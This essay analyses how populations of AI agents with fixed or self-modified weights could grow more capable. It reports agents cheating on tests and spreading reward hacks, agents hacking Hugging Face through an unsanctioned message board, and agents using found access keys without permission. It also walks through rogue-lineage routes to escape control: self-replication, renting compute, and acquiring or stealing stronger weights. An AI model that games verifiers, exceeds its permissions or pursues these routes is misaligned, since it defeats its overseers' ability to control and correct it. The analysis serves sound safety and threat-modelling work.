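Sharing lets one agent's discovery help the rest. If each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a useful trick each day, and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one finds it on the first day is 70%. An agent working alone would need 1,000 days on average. Agents with the same weights would probably do worse, because they tend to miss the same things.

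Agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 used an unsanctioned message board to share information and coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments) used the board. Within four hours, the agents had developed a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test they were taking. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheats.

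According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agent that created the board was running out of its computing budget, so it handed its accumulated work to a new agent with a larger one. The new agent then assigned jobs to others. Keeping knowledge outside any single agent meant the project could continue after its founder had used up its budget.

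But much of what these agents worked out together was how to cheat. A cheat can raise every agent's score on a hacking test without making any of them better at hacking. The incident is good evidence that agents can pass on methods and divide up work, but much weaker evidence that sharing makes them more capable.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran controlled experiments on how cheating spreads among agents. The agents all ran on released models with fixed weights. They received programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code failed. An agent could pass this test only by writing code to fit it, which the instructions forbade. Members of each team shared a file showing the code each had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it.

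When the file contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. In the experiment where Vaid checked for copying, every agent that cheated wrote its own code. The agents took the idea of the cheat from the file, along with evidence that the system would accept it. Both seem to matter. Agents adopted a cheat more often when the file labelled it as accepted, but most also adopted one labelled as rejected.

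Warnings also spread. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. The number fell to 12 when an honest agent posted a warning about the faulty test, and to 2 after a second warning.

An accepted cheat influenced later behavior much less when a new agent had only the previous agent's notes. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first problem came with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%. The influence presumably shrank because it depended on parts of the conversation that the notes left out. A lineage that passes on summaries may lose useful experience in the same way.

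An agent's weights also affect what it does with shared information. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, whereas the other models Vaid tested often cheated. The experiments measured the agents' behavior, not their capability, since some agents cheated even when working alone. But they suggest that if a lineage learns from a shared record and its verifier is faulty, its agents may fill the record with false successes and teach one another to produce more.

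### What prompts can and cannot do in theory

A fixed model reads notes, shared files and records of past attempts as text in its prompt, so how much it can learn from them depends on how far a prompt can change what it does. Proven results on this question seem to contradict each other.

Qiu and colleagues prove that one transformer, whose size and weights stay fixed, can be prompted to compute any function that a program can compute. In the proof, the prompt is itself a program in a very simple language, with instructions to move along two tapes of 0s and 1s, write a digit, jump to another instruction depending on the current digit, or stop. The transformer writes down each step as it carries out the program, so it can work out what is on the tapes from its own record. If a Turing machine (the standard theoretical model of a computer) needs t steps for a computation, the transformer needs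 at most a constant multiple of t log t steps.

Qiu and colleagues designed this transformer's weights for the purpose and assumed that it calculates without rounding errors. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) reports a similar result for an existing model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. With one system prompt, the model correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a simple system that can simulate any computer. It had to keep writing while its context window moved along the text, but its weights stayed the same.

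*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) proves that prompts have limits that fine-tuning doesn't. The proof covers prefixes, which are lists of learned numbers placed before the input at each layer of the model. An ordinary prompt is a special case of a prefix, so it can't do anything that a prefix in the same position can't.

The proof concerns how a model's attention layers divide their attention among the positions in a text. Suppose position i gives a share Aᵢⱼ of its attention to position j. If a prefix takes a share aᵢ of the attention, the share left for j is

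Aᵢⱼ × (1 − aᵢ).

The prefix reduces the attention to every other position by the same factor. If a word gives 60% of its attention to one word and 40% to another, a prefix that takes half of the attention reduces those shares to 30% and 20%. The first word still gets one and a half times as much as the second. Fine-tuning could reverse the order. The prefix can only change the layer's output by mixing in something that doesn't depend on the rest of the text.

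Petrov and colleagues trained a tiny transformer to sort ten digits into ascending order, then tried two ways of making it sort them into descending order. After fine-tuning, it sorted 85% of test sequences correctly. With a trained prefix instead, it sorted none correctly, because the prefix couldn't change the model's learned habit of looking for the smallest digits first.

Prefixes worked much better when the model already had the skills a task needed. A larger network had learned to sort digits in ascending or descending order and to add 1 or 2 to each digit. With a suitable prefix, it could sort the digits in ascending order and then add 1 to each, a combination it had not been trained on, with 93% accuracy. Its accuracy was only 1% when the task was to replace each digit with the number of times that digit occurred. In a separate comparison on this counting task, an adapter (a small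 set of extra weights trained on top of the frozen ones) reached 92% accuracy, while a prefix with the same number of adjustable values scored 0%.

These results are compatible because they are about different transformers. Qiu and colleagues show that some weights allow a prompt to specify any computation. Petrov and colleagues show that no prefix can teach certain simple tasks to some other models, such as one that has only learned to sort in ascending order. A transformer designed to run programs doesn't need new attention patterns for a new task, because the same few operations can run any program. The sorting model never learned such general operations. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* gives a similar reason why its negative results don't conflict with Qiu's.

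Large language models fall between these extremes. Their training covers so many tasks that they can follow many kinds of written procedures, as the Gemini result shows. Petrov and colleagues used mostly toy models and left open how far the limits they found apply to large ones. In a model with several layers, a prefix can also change attention in later layers, though less freely than fine-tuning can. The proof doesn't necessarily cover prompts placed after the input, which matters for agents because their control code keeps adding text as they work.

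Even when a suitable prompt exists, the agent has to find it. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* proves that finding the best prompt of reasonable length for a given task is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Genewein and colleagues show that an idealised predictor that takes every computable pattern into account could be prompted to approximate any computable target. But the prompts might have to be very long, and it is an open problem whether shorter ones would work.

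A rogue lineage can easily run a program, because its scaffold can use an ordinary computer, but knowing which program to write is hard. Like Lu's result, the positive proofs are therefore compatible with a much lower limit on what a lineage could find out for itself.

### The comparison with human culture

People who expect agent populations to become very capable often compare them with human societies. People today can do far more than people 10,000 years ago, although the inherited design of the brain has changed little by comparison. Most of the progress came from knowledge, tools and organisation that each generation passed on to the next. Agents with frozen weights might become more capable in the same way.

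The usual reply to this comparison is that the weights are more like the connections between brain cells, which change throughout life as a person learns. The brain's inherited design is more like a model's architecture and training method. A medical student who reads a textbook and practises for years becomes a doctor who rarely needs the book. An agent with frozen weights would have to reread the relevant pages before every patient, and would benefit from practice only through what it had written down.

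The reply is largely right, although a frozen model can still learn a new task from examples in its context. Genewein and colleagues cite studies in which models typically generalised more flexibly from such examples than from training on them. But this learning disappears with the context. In Vaid's experiments, an influence that was strong within one conversation had almost disappeared when a new agent had to rely on notes.

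People can also benefit from some parts of culture without learning much themselves. Someone who has never learned long division can use a calculator, and a good checklist can prevent mistakes by people who don't know why each item is there. A lineage's saved tools and written procedures could help its agents in the same way. But language models already learned a great deal of written human knowledge in training, so a lineage would gain less from existing books than an uneducated person would. It would have to keep producing new knowledge to advance as human societies did.

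Each generation of children spends many years turning what others have written down into skills of their own. Human history therefore shows how far shared knowledge can take minds that also learn, but we can't tell from it how much of the progress would have happened without that learning. A lineage comes closer to the human case if it can fine-tune its model on its own records.

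## Fine-tuning the weights a lineage already has

Fine-tuning changes the reply a model gives to the same text, while a scaffold edit can change the text the model receives or what the control code does with the reply. What the model learns through fine-tuning takes up no room in the context window, and later copies don't have to reread it. Fine-tuning can also produce behaviour that prompting can't, as it did in Petrov and colleagues' counting task.

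A lineage that fine-tunes its model replaces the weights W in the frozen-weight theorem with new weights W′, and the new limit, V*(W′), may be higher. Experiments are needed to determine how much higher.

### How an adapter works

Training all of a model's weights takes far more memory than running the model, so people often train an adapter instead. The usual kind is called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Take one of the model's matrices, W, a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers. LoRA leaves W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

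W′ = W + BA

At rank 32, B is a 4,096 × 32 matrix and A is a 32 × 4,096 matrix. Together they contain 262,144 new values, 1.6% as many as the 16,777,216 in W.

The product BA is as large as W, so an adapter can alter every entry of the matrix, though not independently. The matrix multiplies a list of 4,096 numbers, x. With the adapter, the result is

W′x = Wx + B(Ax).

A reduces x to 32 numbers, and B turns them into a correction to the output. A rank-32 adapter can therefore respond to at most 32 features of its input. Doubling the rank doubles both that limit and the number of values to train. Adding BA to W once, after training, lets the model run as fast as before.

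Suppose a model consists of 500 such matrices, about 8.4 billion weights in all. A common training method stores about 16 bytes for each value it trains, so training every weight would take about 134 GB of memory. Training rank-32 adapters would take about 2 GB, plus 17 GB to hold the frozen weights. (Both figures leave out the intermediate results of each training step.)

The finished adapters would be 262 MB. The slow home connection that would take almost four hours to upload the whole model could upload the adapters in three and a half minutes. If the model is open-weight, a copy can download the original from a public site and get only the adapters from its parent, which makes fine-tuned weights nearly as easy to inherit as a scaffold edit.

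### Rewriting the scaffold, then training the model

In SIA (May 2026), Hebbar and colleagues changed both the scaffold and the weights of one agent, which ran on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the first scaffold, read the full log of each run, and chose between rewriting the scaffold and training a rank-32 adapter. In all three reported tasks, it rewrote the scaffold until the gains stalled, then switched to training.

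The training was reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a verifier scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Claude also chose the algorithm. When almost all attempts were poor, it picked one that gives each attempt a training weight proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the attempt's score and a smaller β concentrates training on the best attempts. With β = 0.3 and three attempts scoring 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0, the best attempt gets 91% of the training weight.

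The three tasks were classifying Chinese criminal cases, writing a fast GPU program for an operation used in predicting protein structure, and cleaning up measurements of gene activity in single cells, which often record an active gene as inactive.

| Task | First scaffold | Best scaffold, original weights | With training as well | Previous best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charges (accuracy) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 45.0% |
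| GPU program (1,500 / running time in microseconds) | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 | 1.292 |
| Gene activity (score out of 1) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 0.240 |

The GPU result is the most striking, because scaffold changes cut the running time only to 12,483 microseconds and training then cut it to 1,017.

The gene-activity result counts against Hebbar and colleagues' view that only training can give a model knowledge of a subject. The improvement came from two lines of code that round the estimates to whole numbers and remove negative ones. A scaffold can easily contain those lines, so the original weights could still have performed better, but the search over scaffolds missed this improvement. An agent with the original weights could also run the fast GPU program, since it is just text. Training clearly helped the model find better programs, but this is weaker evidence that scaffold changes could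 no longer improve performance.

The legal result of 70.1% probably overstates how well the model would do on new cases. During training, the model earned rewards by writing classification programs, which the system ran on the same 913 test cases that determined the final score. The model may therefore have learned to write programs that suit those particular cases.

Hexo Labs, the company that built SIA, wrote the paper, which covers only three of the tasks the company has tried. It has no error bars, no test of training without the scaffold changes, and no comparison with a longer scaffold search. The model also needed separate training for each task. Claude made all the decisions, so gpt-oss-120b did not improve itself. A lineage would have to make those decisions with its own model or pay for access to another.

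### Training on self-written data

A model can also write its own training examples and then train on them, as in SEAL, a method from 2025. An agent that has read the manual for some new server software might write fifty questions and answers about it and fine-tune on those. Its copies could then use the software without the manual in their context. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues count this kind of training among the changes that can raise the capability ceiling itself.

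Repeated training carries a risk of forgetting, because old and new skills use the same weights. An adapter of rank 1 shows why. It has a single column b and a single row a, and it changes the output for an input x by

b × (a · x),

where a · x is one number that measures how strongly x contains the feature the adapter responds to. Suppose this number is 1 for inputs from a new task and 0.2 for inputs from an old one. The old task then gets a fifth of a correction that was meant for something else. Only inputs for which a · x is exactly 0 are safe. One such shift may do no harm, but a lineage that trained after every task would accumulate hundreds of them.

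A lineage could reduce the damage by mixing old examples into the new training data. It could also keep a separate adapter for each kind of task and load the one it needs. Forty adapters of 262 MB take up 10.5 GB, less than the model itself. But separate adapters don't combine what they have learned, so the lineage loses some of the benefit of learning many things in one model.

### A model that edits its own weights

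*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that changed its weights more directly, by writing code that overwrites them without any training. The agent ran on Qwen3.5-27B and did household tasks in a text simulation, such as cooling a mug and putting it in a cabinet. Each task allowed up to 50 steps, with up to 512 tokens per reply. Nearly half of the model's replies on the test tasks hit the token limit before naming an action, which wasted the step.

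The agent worked on itself in four sessions, called nights. In each, it could read records of its practice tasks, inspect the numbers inside its own network, and compare an edited copy of itself with the unedited one on the same tasks. Before keeping an edit, the agent had to test it on 256 previously unavailable practice tasks.

On the second night, the agent found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished concise replies from those that ran too long. It tried the wrong place in the network and then the wrong direction before making a rank-1 change to one matrix. The night's work took 7.7 hours on one GPU. With this edit, the agent completed 45.2% of new tasks, up from 41.6%, and the share of steps it wasted fell from 45.9% to 39.5%.

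The agent kept nothing from the other three nights. On the fourth night, an edit looked good in the agent's own small tests but failed on the reserved tasks, so the agent withdrew it. The agent improved once and then failed twice to build on that improvement, though the paper calls the process recursive self-improvement.

Fan and colleagues gave the same procedure to three smaller models in the same family. The 2-billion-parameter model did the tasks too poorly for the tests to measure anything. The 4-billion model found no edit that helped. The 9-billion model edited itself without testing the change, and the edit failed on the reserved tasks. Only the 27-billion model found a change that lasted. One success in four nights is too little evidence to establish a threshold, but it fits the idea that a model must already be fairly capable to improve its own weights.

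The edit also fixed a fault that a scaffold might have fixed more easily, for instance by allowing longer replies. The agent wasted fewer steps after the edit, but there is little sign that it planned better. The edit was safe largely because the researchers had designed tests that kept bad edits out. A lineage without such tests could pass a harmful edit on to all its copies.

### What a lineage would need

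To fine-tune its own model, a lineage needs the weights, hardware, data and a verifier. An agent that calls a commercial model over the internet usually lacks the weights, so fine-tuning is mainly an option for lineages that run open-weight models.

An agent with money can rent hardware or buy training as a service. Together AI's *Together Post-Training*, for example, offers to run the infrastructure for customers who want to train open models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi, and lets them keep the result. A lineage that used such a service would need an account, which the company could close. Lambert (2026) also argues in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that the complete process used for the best models is quickly becoming less accessible because of the resources it takes.

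A lineage could train on the successful attempts in its own records. The verifier that decides which attempts succeeded matters more here than it does for notes. If it wrongly passes attempts that cheated, training on them builds the habit of cheating into the model, whereas a bad note can be deleted later.

The lineage also needs skill. Training a model well involves many choices, and a poor choice can leave the model worse than it was.

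### How well agents train models unaided

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured this skill. It gave each agent a base model, which has learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions, and a benchmark to improve it on. The agent had internet access and ten hours on a single H100 GPU, but no starter code or training data. Renting the GPU for that long costs up to about $30. Each agent faced 28 of these jobs, one for each pairing of four base models (1.7 to 4 billion parameters) with seven benchmarks.

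In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that initially scored zero, at writing short programs. It found a public dataset, wrote a filter to remove test questions, and started training an adapter on 203,178 examples. The training timed out after nearly six hours. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished a shorter run, and added a missing configuration file, after which the model scored 28.7%. The agent used the remaining time to train once more on 30,000 examples, which raised the score to 37.3%.

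By November 2026 the scores had risen a good deal. The later results in this table come from *TrainExplorer* (2026), which presents a scaffold designed for training models:

| What produced the score | Average over the benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Base models, no training | 7.5% |
| Base models, no training, with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code (best agent in March) | 23.2% |
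| GLM-5.2 in Claude Code | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 36.2% |
| GLM-5.2 in TrainExplorer | 39.0% |
| The developers' own trained versions | 51.1% |

A few worked examples in the prompt improved the base models' scores about two thirds as much as the best agent's training did in March. The agents' training partly just taught the models to answer in the right format. On a set of graduate-level science questions, one base model scored 8.5% before this training, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

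Comparing GLM-5.2's two scaffolds suggests that scaffold changes and weight changes help each other. In Claude Code, the agent usually kept refining its first idea and switched to a different training strategy only 9.5% of the time. TrainExplorer adds a library drawn from more than 300 papers and changes one part of the training process at a time, so the agent can tell what made a difference. With TrainExplorer, the agent switched strategy 37.5% of the time and scored 7.3 points higher. A lineage could find a better scaffold first and then use it to train a better model.

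Agents did best on narrow targets. In the March tests, one agent raised Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a benchmark for calling software functions, where Google's version scores 67%. Rank and colleagues point out that companies use thousands of GPU hours to train their models for many uses, whereas an agent in this test could sacrifice the model's other abilities to raise a single score.

The overall scores probably overstate how much a rogue lineage could gain by fine-tuning its own weights, because the agents were training models much weaker than themselves. The model a rogue agent runs on has already had the general training that accounts for most of the gains in the table, so it starts closer to the developers' version, which no agent has matched on average. The narrow successes are more relevant, because in those cases agents improved on what the developers had achieved.

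Some agents also cheated by training on the test questions, using access keys they had found to generate data without permission, or downloading a version that the developers had already trained. Downloading a trained version would be a sensible shortcut for a rogue lineage.

These skills may improve quickly, because researchers are now training models to have them. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to generate many tasks for practicing model training, so that a model can learn the skill itself and depend less on its scaffold. But training a small model is only part of AI research, and early evidence suggests that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D as a whole (Owen 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

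### The case that reinforcement learning adds no new abilities

How much more capable fine-tuning could make a lineage depends partly on whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before or only makes its existing abilities more reliable.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics and programming, and gave both many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens and hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version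 did.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school-level problems each model could solve. The base model produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The base model was also reasonably likely to produce the trained model's solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training mostly directs a model towards solutions it could already find, and makes it miss some others it could find before.

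The way a common training algorithm assigns credit helps explain the result. The model makes a group of attempts at one problem, and each attempt with reward r gets an advantage of

(r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. If 1 of 16 attempts is correct, its advantage is 3.87 and each of the others has −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

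Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 100 attempts. A group of 16 attempts will contain no correct one 85% of the time, so the problem will usually have no effect on training, while other problems still change the weights. Yet the base model would have had a 92% chance of solving it within 256 attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the losses are concentrated on problems like this, where correct solutions are rare. It also describes a partial remedy, which is to keep the model close to its original behaviour on such problems and train it hard only on those it solves more often.

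### The replies

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) cites exceptions, in which reinforcement learning occasionally produced correct solutions that the base model could not originally reach. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that the standard method stalls because the problems that most require new reasoning provide no reward. It argues that a curriculum of problems that become harder as the model improves can overcome this.

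Training that only makes rare successes more common could still teach a model to solve a problem it practically never solved before, if the curriculum starts with easier problems. Suppose a hard problem requires two tricks, and the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of using each correctly. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts, too rarely for training to reinforce. But if easier problems require only one of the tricks, a few thousand attempts at those will produce some successes to learn from. Once training has raised the chance for each trick to one in two, the model will solve the hard problem in a quarter of its attempts.

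The two sides therefore disagree partly about how rare a correct answer must be before it counts as impossible. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, with an astronomical number of attempts, even random text would contain the right answer. Their test is meaningful because they used practical numbers of attempts.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) investigated how reinforcement learning had raised one 4-billion-parameter model's success rate on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the base model write the solutions but inserted the trained model's choice of token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was about 4% of the time. This raised the base model's success rate to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the full gain.

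Some of the gain was easy to get without changing the weights. The trained model began its solutions with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin with the same word raised its success rate to 13.2%. Control code that can set the start of a reply could do this. Rules for inserting words such as "Wait" didn't reproduce the rest of the gain, and neither did a method that makes the base model favour its own most likely solutions.

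With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model alone solved 61.4%. This is consistent with the view that training makes a model's attempts less varied. However, the mixture used the trained model at every step, so the result doesn't show that the base model could have found the key choices on its own.

The evidence on the standard method mostly supports Yue and colleagues, but it comes from fairly small models. They expect that larger-scale training or long interaction with an environment might give a different result.

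### A second, higher ceiling

If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable, a lineage that fine-tunes its model can become only slightly more capable than one with fixed weights. Suppose the model solves 20% of a set of tasks in one attempt and 60% in 256 attempts. Training could raise the success rate on a single attempt to 60% at most. A fixed-weight lineage with a good verifier could already solve that 60% by trying repeatedly, so for these tasks training would mainly save computing time.

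Even this could matter a lot. A lineage could train on practice tasks that have a verifier, then use the skill on tasks that don't have one or that allow only one attempt. Gains in reliability also compound over long jobs, so an agent that gets each step right more often can be much more capable, even if it could already do every step.

If suitable training adds abilities, the second ceiling could be much higher. The lineage could train on each new success to learn to solve something harder, and its progress would depend on how long it could keep finding problems of the right difficulty with answers it could check. The model's fixed number of weights would still impose some limit, but a pause in progress might only mean that the lineage had run out of suitable problems.

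Yue and colleagues found that training on solutions written by a stronger model does add new reasoning patterns. A lineage with access to a stronger model's answers could therefore raise the limit on its capabilities, whichever side is right about reinforcement learning.

A lineage that fine-tunes with adapters can recover the original model by switching the adapter off. It could use the original model, whose outputs are more varied, to search for solutions to unfamiliar problems, and the fine-tuned model for familiar tasks. Its capability ceiling is then at least as high as that of a fixed-weight lineage with the same model, tools and computing budget, provided that training doesn't use up resources the lineage needs for other things.

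## Switching to stronger weights

A lineage that fine-tunes its model has to supply its own data, hardware and skill. If it replaces the model instead, it can benefit from the much larger sums AI companies spend on training. It could download a newer open-weight model, pay a provider for access to a stronger one, or obtain stolen weights.

### Downloading a newer open-weight model

At the beginning of December 2026, the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The company released the weights on 4 November, allowing anyone to run the model independently, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The public download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, includes the commands for installing and starting it. An agent can follow them without anyone's permission, but it needs suitable hardware.

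The model has 2.8 trillion parameters. They take up about 5.6 TB at two bytes each, or 1.4 TB if each is rounded to four bits, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. Only about 104 billion parameters are active at a time. This saves a lot of computation but little memory, because the next piece of text may need different ones, so all of them have to be readily available.

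An H100 GPU has 80 GB of memory, so even the four-bit version would fill 18 of them before the model processed any text. Running it would in practice take three servers with eight GPUs each, which would cost about $52,000 a month at $3 per GPU-hour. With newer 288 GB GPUs, one server of eight would be enough. Either setup is far beyond a home computer. Martindale (2026) made the same point about the model's predecessor in *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry*.

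A lineage may therefore have to choose between spreading widely and running the best model. Guan and colleagues' worm used a model that fits on a single GPU, and far more machines have one GPU than twenty-four. Copies that shared one large installation would all stop working if somebody shut it down.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, points out that no one can recall weights once people have downloaded them. But a developer can still decline to publish its next model, and a government can forbid publication. The US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Hardware is easier to control than weights because a cloud company can close the account of a customer it distrusts.

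### Whether agents can install a model themselves

*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests the separate skills that self-replication requires. Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, cover getting money and computing power, copying weights out of a protected system, installing a model on a new machine and keeping it running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 families on the hardest versions of the tasks. The models could rent cloud servers and copy weights past simple security, but they had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep working for long.

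AISI later reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that success on its replication tests rose from about 5% for models from 2023 to about 60% for the best models of 2025. The worm experiment in 2026 tested the installation step in a more realistic setting, and the agent completed it in about two thirds of attempts.

These results don't show whether an agent could install the strongest open model. In the experiments on hacking and self-replication, agents copied Qwen3.5-122B from host to host, but it has less than a twentieth as many parameters as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Splitting a model across several servers requires configuring a fast network between them, and a fault in any one server can stop the whole model. Still, this is ordinary technical work with public instructions. Paying for the servers without attracting attention may be harder.

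### Calling a stronger model through a provider

An agent that calls its model over the internet needs only an account and a way to pay, not GPUs. It can use the newest closed models the day they come out, whereas a lineage that relies on downloaded weights has to wait for an open-weight model of similar strength.

The provider can end this access at any time, and it can read the requests. Identity checks, which gave agents trouble in RepliBench, are another obstacle. If the model is open-weight, one company's refusal matters less because other companies can sell access to the same weights. The strongest public models are closed, and a closed model is available only from its developer and a few partners, so a rogue AI would have fewer sellers to persuade or deceive.

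A lineage could keep much of what it had gained from a closed model even after the provider closed its account. During a month with a good model, it could have the model rewrite the lineage's scaffold, solve difficult problems and write out the solutions. It could later train its own model on those solutions. Yue and colleagues found that this kind of training can add reasoning patterns that reinforcement learning did not.

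The stronger model might also refuse to cooperate. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 always reported the faulty test that other models often exploited. A lineage's inherited files can contain an instruction for the agent to keep copying itself, but the new weights determine whether the agent follows it. A downloaded model might refuse too, although someone with the weights can try to train the refusals away.

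### Stolen weights

A stolen copy of a closed model would have the advantages of both other routes, since it would be as strong as the original and no provider could refuse to serve it. It could even be stronger than any public model, because companies finish training models before they release them.

To use it, the lineage would need to get past the developer's security or find somebody who already had. It would also need hardware on the scale Kimi K3.1 Pro requires, or larger, and software that can run a model whose design may be secret. RepliBench showed that agents could copy weights when security was simple, but not that they could do so at a company that defends its weights as its most valuable property.

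The developer can protect the weights beforehand but has no reliable way to delete a stolen copy. It can warn cloud companies to look for the model, and police can seize machines running it. A theft would raise the limit on the lineage's capability only once, and the lineage would need another theft or a better public model to raise it again.

### The cost of training a comparable model

A rough calculation shows why a lineage would depend on other people's models. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token of training text. Moonshot has not published how much text it used, so suppose it was 30 trillion tokens. With 104 billion active parameters, the number of operations is

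6 × (104 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵.

Training the model would take 13 million hours on an H100 that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which would cost $39 million at $3 an hour. A lineage with a hundred such GPUs would need about 15 years. For the same $39 million, it could run the finished model on 24 rented GPUs for more than 60 years.

This covers only one successful run of the main training, and leaves out failed experiments, salaries, data collection and the reinforcement learning that follows. Cottier and colleagues estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and that on this trend the largest would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. A rogue lineage might steal or earn enough money to fine-tune a model, but a lineage that could afford to train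 a frontier model would already be as rich as a large company.

### A ceiling that rises in steps

Suppose a lineage always moves to the best model it can obtain and run. If the models within its reach at time t have weights W₁, W₂, …, Wₙ, its ceiling is

C(t) = the largest of V*(W₁), V*(W₂), …, V*(Wₙ).

Between releases, C(t) stays roughly constant, and the lineage can only improve its scaffold or fine-tune. C(t) jumps when somebody releases a better model, so the size and timing of the jumps depend on AI companies. C(t) never falls for a lineage that keeps its old weights, but a lineage that relies on a provider can lose access to its strongest model overnight.

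One such advance came in the summer of 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. The British and American governments' AI testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, tried it on a simulated network attack for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed reported that it reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model at such attacks in June, had reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. The later steps are harder, so the gap between Kimi K3 and the American models is larger than it looks.

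Kimi K3.1 Pro followed about a hundred days after K3's weights were due. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the score rose from 33.3% to 81%. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. The gain therefore also shows how much a large company can add to an existing model through further training. The test allows only three attempts per task, so we can't tell from it whether the training created new abilities or made rare successes common.

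### How far open-weight models are behind

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap in days by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each major open-weight model's score on an index of overall capability. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

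When Kimi's weights came out, 29 days before Raschka's comparison, the gap with the closed models was 64 days. It has grown by a day every day since, and will keep growing until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Even a lineage that switches promptly improves in steps, so its distance from the closed models depends on when one measures it.

Averages over longer periods are similar. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. Mozilla gets about 4.4 months by fitting a trend to METR's measurements of time horizons. The gap seems larger for hacking, which would matter a great deal to a rogue lineage. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking skills. AISI estimated four to seven months in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight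 AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

Public benchmarks may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison on 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private ones. One possible reason is that developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. A lineage limited to cheap hardware couldn't run the leading open-weight models, so its lag would be longer than any of these figures.

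### A year on the same model

Time horizons give a rough idea of what a lineage loses by keeping its weights. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), estimates that these horizons double about every 3.6 months. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours.

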